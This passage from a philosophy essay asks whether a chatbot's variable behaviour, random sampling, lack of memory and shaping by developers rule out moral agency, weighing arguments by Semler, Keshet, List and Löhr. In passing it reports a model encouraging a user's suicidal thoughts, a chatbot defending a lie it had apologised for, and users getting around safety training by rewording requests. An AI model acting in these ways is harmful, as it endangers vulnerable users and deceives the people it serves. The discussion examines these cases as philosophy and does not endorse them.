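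The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a researcher rates the warmth of answers from many models, each presenting several personas in several conversations. The variance is 0.25 between models, 0.5 between personas of the same model, 0.3 between conversations with the same persona, and 0.2 between answers in the same conversation, for a total of 1.25.

| What counts as one individual | Variance within individuals | Share of variance between individuals |
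|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 20% |
| The persona | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 60% |
| The conversation | 0.2 | 84% |

A language model's behaviour varies about as much as a person's if we treat the trained model as the individual. The comparison relies on earlier studies, which attributed 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in people's behaviour to differences between people. If we instead treat each conversation as the individual, the same answers make chatbots look far steadier than any human being.

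The choice also determines what each term of the formula means. Han and colleagues instructed one agent to be reserved and another to be outgoing. If the individual is the trained model, those instructions are part of the situation, and the difference between the agents is variation within one individual. If the individual is the persona, the instructions help set its stable level, and the agents are two individuals with different personalities.

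Treating the trained model as the individual makes sense for a safety tester, who needs to know everything it might do under any instructions. The model also stays the same until the developer changes it. But a model that plays a kind tutor for one user and a cruel villain for another would then count as extremely erratic, even if both users got the character they asked for.

The persona is closer to what people usually mean by a chatbot's character, but it is hard to say when one persona ends and another begins. When Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, the assistant persona may have behaved terribly, or a different persona may have replaced it. If it was replaced, the assistant persona was consistent while it was present. A researcher who can always attribute bad behaviour to a new persona will never find an inconsistent one, so she has to decide what counts as the same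 persona before she sees the results.

A single conversation has the continuity that personas lack, because the model can refer back to everything that still fits in its context. Drift during a conversation therefore counts as change within one individual. But many conversations last only minutes, too short to have the stable weekly averages that Fleeson found in people.

The trained model or a carefully defined persona is therefore the better choice for a comparison with those averages. The researcher still has to choose which conversations to include. Just as Nadia's average extraversion depended on her timetable, a chatbot's average honesty may depend on how many test questions invite flattery. The researcher could use a representative sample of real conversations, but then the average could change because users start asking different questions, even if the model stays the same.

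## Whether a chatbot's variable character could make it an agent

A user who catches a chatbot in a lie may get an apology when she asks about it. If she asks the same question in a new conversation, the chatbot may defend the lie instead. Some critics conclude that a chatbot's persona changes too easily for there to be anyone to blame.

### The objection from instability

One version of the objection, found in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable standpoint of their own. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives instability as one reason for caution about calling LLM-based systems agents, because their behaviour can change when a user repeats or paraphrases a prompt.

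The philosopher Jen Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), gives a fuller version of this argument. A good reason to credit a being with beliefs and desires is that they help explain what it does. If we had to credit a chatbot with new beliefs each time someone reworded a question, those beliefs would explain very little. Semler thinks moral agents must be able to act intentionally, and that this requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. On this view, a chatbot without such states cannot do wrong.

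One reply is that a stable agent lies behind a chatbot's changing personas, as an actor lies behind her roles. Semler answers that we have independent evidence of the person behind an actor's roles. Lupita Nyong'o behaves very differently from film to film, but her interviews show that the same person plays all the parts. Semler finds no comparable evidence for ChatGPT, and cites a comparison by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and answers accordingly, whereas a chatbot may pick nothing, answer in ways that fit many objects, and name a different one each time the user regenerates the last answer.

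That example suggests that some of a chatbot's answers don't reflect any settled state, but this may not be true of all of them. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning could record an object there and keep to it for the rest of the game.

### The reply from the human case

People's behaviour also varies a great deal, which suggests a reply:

1. The behaviour of ordinary adults varies widely from one moment and situation to the next.
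2. Ordinary adults are moral agents.
3. So wide variation in behaviour does not by itself rule out moral agency.
4. So wide variation in a chatbot's behaviour does not by itself rule out moral agency either.

The first premise has strong support from experience sampling, and hardly anyone rejects the second. A critic could still object that chatbots vary far more than people do, but that depends on the model and on what counts as one chatbot. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a questionnaire about moral values while the models played assigned characters. The models' robustness, a measure based on how much their answers varied within a single character, differed by more than a factor of ten. Variability might therefore rule out agency for some models but not others.

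The reply removes one objection to counting a chatbot as a moral agent, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot is one. The weather also varies around stable averages, and nobody concludes from this that it is a moral agent.

Semler could also accept all four steps. People are often inconsistent, but Semler points out that their inconsistencies stand out against a background of fairly consistent beliefs and desires. On this view, the amount of variation matters less than what produces it, and the comparison between people and chatbots could fail if their variation has different causes.

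### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Some of a chatbot's variation comes from random sampling. The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this gives a model anything like free choice. His argument covers systems based on the transformer, the network design behind most language models:

1. Only a being that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
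2. A being can commit itself in this way only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
3. A being that meets these conditions has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have no intrinsic intentionality and are not capable of self-attributed action, so they do not have this kind of free will.
5. So it is a mistake to hold transformer-based systems morally responsible.

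Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver's act expresses a commitment, however bad, and she can be asked to answer for it.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the woman's intrinsic. Self-attributed action means taking an act as one's own. Someone who makes a promise understands that she has committed herself, and can later recognise whether she kept it.

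The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Developers train a model to predict text, and Keshet thinks this teaches it statistical regularities without any grasp of meaning. He draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He thinks models that also process images or sound do only a little better, because text still dominates what they produce. He adds that a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disown an answer.

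Sampling makes a chatbot's answer less predictable, but it doesn't make anyone the author of that answer. Keshet says the same of models that generate several lines of reasoning and select one. They may select the most frequent or the most consistent line, but he denies that they recognise it as the better reason.

Keshet then answers four objections. Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well. Keshet replies that this does not make the system's states meaningful to the system itself. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or in silicon. Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it, and without owning what it produces.

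Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do, as long as their acts come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says models fail it, because their behaviour is governed by statistical correlations and they do not recognise reasons as reasons. To the last objection, that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments, Keshet answers that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep promises and later a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

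Keshet's reply to functionalists is too quick. They consider how a system's internal states interact, as well as its inputs and outputs, and can say that a state means something to the system when it plays the right part in those interactions. Keshet needs to explain what else meaning requires. His reply to compatibilists assumes that a process cannot be both statistical and responsive to reasons. Semler, who also denies that current systems are agents, warns against a similar inference using Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's example of a piano, which can produce harmony even though we can describe it as hammers striking strings.

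### Random error in people

Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but a being whose behaviour involves chance may still be able to choose. Fleeson and Jayawickreme include random error among the processes that produce human behaviour. Suppose Clara, who keeps 70 per cent of her promises, is almost undecided about going out, and a chance event in her brain tips her towards staying at home. The chance event adds nothing to her agency, but it doesn't cancel her agency, because her own weighing of the reasons made the decision close.

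The important question is therefore how a being arrives at the probabilities. Dev's die gives the same chances whatever is at stake, whereas a language model computes new probabilities for every context. The table compares two hypothetical chatbots advising a shopper who has received too much change. It gives the probability that each tells her to return the money.

| What the chatbot reads | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
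|---|---|---|
| The original question | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The question, plus the fact that the cashier must repay any shortfall | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| The question in different words | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| The question after a story about a foul smell | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Both chatbots draw their answers at random, but A's probabilities change mainly when the shopper has a stronger reason to return the money, while B's change mainly with details that give the shopper no reason either way. Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that some small models are at least partly like B. People are too, if the smell of a bakery affects whether they help a stranger.

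A developer can also remove sampling by setting the temperature to zero. Keshet would not agree that this turns a model into an agent, so his case against model agency depends on intentionality and ownership. But A's pattern does not prove that A recognises a reason. Many people have written that it is wrong to let a cashier suffer for a mistake, and a model could reproduce that pattern without caring about cashiers.

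### Who shapes the pattern

Much of a chatbot's character comes from the developers who train the model, the operators who build products on it and write standing instructions, and the users who add their own. Much of a person's character also comes from other people. Nobody would be responsible for anything if responsibility required control over everything that formed one's character. The philosopher Christian List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a judge who holds someone responsible for breaking a contract does not ask whether that person had such control.

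Semler sees a difference in what the shaping achieves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rank a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers that people would rank highly. If the raters preferred sexist answers, the model would learn to give them. Semler compares the model to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is not a moral reason.

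Children, like chatbots, learn from praise and scolding, and a child whose parents reward sexism may well become sexist. Semler answers that children later become able to reflect critically on what they have learned, while pattern recognition and human feedback do not seem to give models this ability. If so, the relevant difference is this ability rather than the source of the training. Approval may help children learn to reflect critically, so we cannot assume that it could never help a machine do so.

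Other people also still control a chatbot after its training. An operator can give it a new persona for every conversation, and users can sometimes get around its safety training by the way they word a request. This makes a chatbot look more like Iris, with her hidden handler, than like someone with a strict upbringing.

However, employees also take instructions and remain agents, because they can refuse for a reason. The comparison with Iris holds if the chatbot does what its operator instructs regardless of the reasons against it. The comparison is weaker if the chatbot refuses a harmful instruction because of the harm, and would still refuse it if it were worded in an unfamiliar way. Even then, the operator who gave the instruction would deserve blame, as a manager does for telling her staff to lie.

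### Remembering and answering for an act

A language model does not remember its earlier conversations unless the software around it supplies a record. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that this is a barrier to treating the model as a stable subject of responsibility. If a human counsellor keeps making the same mistake, her clients can hold her past against her and expect her to change. A model has no such moral history of its own, and any history that exists is in databases and logs that companies control.

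This argument confuses being an agent at the time of an act with being able to answer for the act later. A thief who develops severe amnesia the day after a burglary was still a moral agent when he broke in. His amnesia affects whether he can explain himself or make amends afterward. Similarly, if a chatbot can't remember a conversation the next day, that does not show that it wasn't an agent during the conversation.

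A conversation may also last long enough for a chatbot to answer, to some extent, for what it has said. On Chamberlain's reading of Hume, whatever in a person outlasts her act need only last a few minutes. A chatbot's lie stays in the context, so the user can challenge it and the next answer can take the challenge into account. But if the conversation ends and leaves no trace, an apology won't change how the chatbot treats the next user. People blame wrongdoers partly to change how they treat others later. Semler thinks genuine artificial agents would have to keep learning after their release.

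A store of past conversations could help a chatbot qualify as an agent. List holds that free will, if an AI system has it, belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it. The store could then be part of the agent, much as a diary might be part of a forgetful person's memory. But the operator may be able to edit or delete the store, and then the chatbot would not have much control over its own history, like a person whose employer could rewrite her diary.

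Giving a chatbot memory would not satisfy everyone. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that if asserters must be open to sanctions, two early chatbot systems, LaMDA and Sparrow, were poor candidates for making assertions, because losing credibility was not bad for them. They had no interests that a sanction could damage. This is a serious difference from people, but it counts more clearly against punishing a chatbot than against judging that it did wrong. We can blame dead people even though they have nothing left to lose, but unlike these chatbots, they had interests when they acted.

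### Functional accounts of agency

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two broad positions on whether AI systems can be moral agents. Accommodating views allow that a system could be one if its functional organisation were complex enough. Sceptics object, for example, that current systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they act merely in accordance with reasons and not for them.

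Semler reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders were already arguing in 2004 that computer systems can be moral agents. Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) applies a similar view to language models. Porter gave the models moral dilemmas and added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. The temperature was zero, so random sampling could not explain any change in the answers. According to Porter, the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in what they had said, and so showed a degree of moral agency and free will.

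Porter's test is too easy to pass. The hypothesis would have failed the test if the models' decisions had stayed the same, but a model that changed its decisions for bad reasons would also have passed. Milgram's volunteers adjusted to social pressure, which is why some philosophers doubt that they were responding to reasons. Porter also says that models can experience cognitive dissonance, defined as psychological discomfort, but a corrected answer is not evidence of discomfort.

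List offers a more careful defence. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The third condition involves two comparisons. When List raises his arm to vote yes, he would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. To apply the conditions to a machine, he asks whether the best explanation of its behaviour has to mention goals and choices, or whether describing its algorithm explains it just as well. He treats good explanations in terms of goals and choices as evidence of agency, but not as what agency consists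 in.

List also considers the objection that models give inconsistent answers and so have no real beliefs. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate map of the world is useful for prediction. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompts changed. Semler doubts that models would develop beliefs just because beliefs are useful. Separate passages for food and air would have prevented choking, but people didn't evolve them, and training may likewise produce shortcuts that work well enough.

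List does not claim that any current system has free will, although he notes that Frank Martela has argued that agents built on language models do. Meeting List's conditions for free will would not be enough for moral agency. A chess program might have a goal, a choice of moves and internal states that determine which move it makes, but no understanding of right and wrong.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an agent needs only weak responsiveness to reasons. Current models arguably show some already, since they could hardly help users without keeping track of those users' reasons. The paper suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons might also be able to respond to its own.

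Together, these arguments pose a serious challenge. Suppose a chatbot had goals, could act in different ways, controlled its acts through its own representations, and responded to moral reasons in a pattern others could understand. It would seem to have everything that made Clara responsible for leaving her friend at the station. Anyone who denied that it was an agent would have to say what else Clara has and why responsibility depends on it.

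The argument is weakest where it moves from recognizing other people's reasons to having one's own. A con artist can know exactly what matters to his victims without caring about it himself. Similarly, a chatbot may predict that a user will treat a stranger's pain as a reason to help, without the chatbot treating it as a reason. A functionalist can reply that the chatbot does treat the pain as a reason if the pain reliably affects what it does, including when no user seems to care. Such behavior would be much better evidence that the chatbot has reasons of its own than a well-written moral argument would be.

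### When a chatbot makes a promise

The philosopher Guido Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions and promises normally create commitments to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn, you in particular can hold me to it. He thinks that when a chatbot tells a user it will order her a new product as soon as the product is available, we can only describe this as a promise. Someone should then be answerable to her if the order never goes through.

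Many philosophers think a company or an engineer speaks through the chatbot, as a client does through a lawyer. Löhr agrees that this fits some cases. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks should complain to Amazon. But he also imagines a future Alexa that has learned from its owner for a year and whose manual warns her to expect mistakes. She asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon never promised her that the oven would be on, and it sold her a system that works as advertised. Its engineers did not control the mistake and could not have predicted it. Löhr concludes that the assistant itself seems responsible for what it said.

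He thinks this leaves us with a dilemma. Either chatbots do not really make promises and assertions, and we have no good language for what they do, or we must broaden the concept of responsibility to include them. He prefers to broaden the concept.

Löhr gives a good reason to think that companies cannot answer personally for every sentence a chatbot produces. But if nobody else is responsible for the cold dinner, perhaps nobody is responsible for it at all. And broadening the concept to cover chatbots provides no evidence that they can recognise reasons or deserve resentment. The new concept might help us track which chatbot to correct, as a sports league uses penalty points, without making any chatbot a moral agent.

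His argument also depends on the assistant learning after it is sold. If a model stops learning before release and the developer can test it, the developer has more control over its mistakes and is easier to hold accountable for them.

### What Semler requires

Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act in ways that are morally right or wrong, which requires moral concepts and the ability to act intentionally. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame, so it must also respond to moral reasons and understand morality well enough to know why its actions matter. Semler's example of the first kind is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment. Lennie knows to some extent that killing is wrong, so he acts wrongly when he kills, but he is not responsible for it.

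Semler's requirements for agency include neither consciousness nor a consistent character, so a chatbot with a highly variable character could still qualify. Variability is not a requirement either, so it would not help the chatbot qualify. Semler treats instability as evidence about whether a system has the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires.

Semler concludes that existing systems are not moral agents of either kind, because they lack mental states and respond to moral reasons in at most a rudimentary way. Part of the evidence comes from experiments by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. Language models were better at a simple letter-shifting cipher when the answer was a common phrase, and better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse. Semler thinks the goal of predicting text explains such results better than beliefs would. The evidence is suggestive, but people also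 find it easier to say the alphabet forwards than backwards, even though they have beliefs. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, so its conclusion is based on models that developers have since replaced, but its requirements apply equally to newer systems.

Semler suggests that future systems might come closer to agency if they had a connection to the world beyond language and, probably, a new design combining a language model with several kinds of memory. Such a system might become a deontic agent before it became a responsible one. It could then do something wrong for which nobody was to blame, although people might deserve blame for putting it in that position.

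### What evidence would move each side

Defenders of functional accounts should lose confidence if most chatbots resemble B in the table. Researchers can test this by changing the moral reasons in a case while keeping the wording as similar as possible, and then changing the wording while keeping the reasons the same. They would need unfamiliar cases, since a model's training data may include thousands of discussions of the familiar ones. They could also look for List's causal control by altering a model's internal representation of someone's pain and checking whether its decisions change to match. If they found no such representation, or if altering it made no difference, a good record of moral answers would be much less impressive.

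Semler's doubts should weaken if a system kept the same beliefs when users reworded their questions, retained what it learned from criticism, and followed moral reasons even where its training had rewarded something else. The last would be especially important because it would distinguish concern for morality from approval-seeking.

It is harder to say what would persuade Keshet. He thinks symbols need a connection to sensory experience, so a robot that learned the word "hot" by touching things might meet one of his objections. But he also denies that language expressing a commitment is evidence of one, so he would probably not be persuaded if the robot apologised for burning someone and took more care the next time. Yet we usually judge whether people stand by their commitments by what they say and do. Keshet could reply that other people have bodies and brains like ours, so it is reasonable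 to trust these signs in them. That would explain why we need better evidence for a machine than for a person, but it would not show that the machine lacks commitments.
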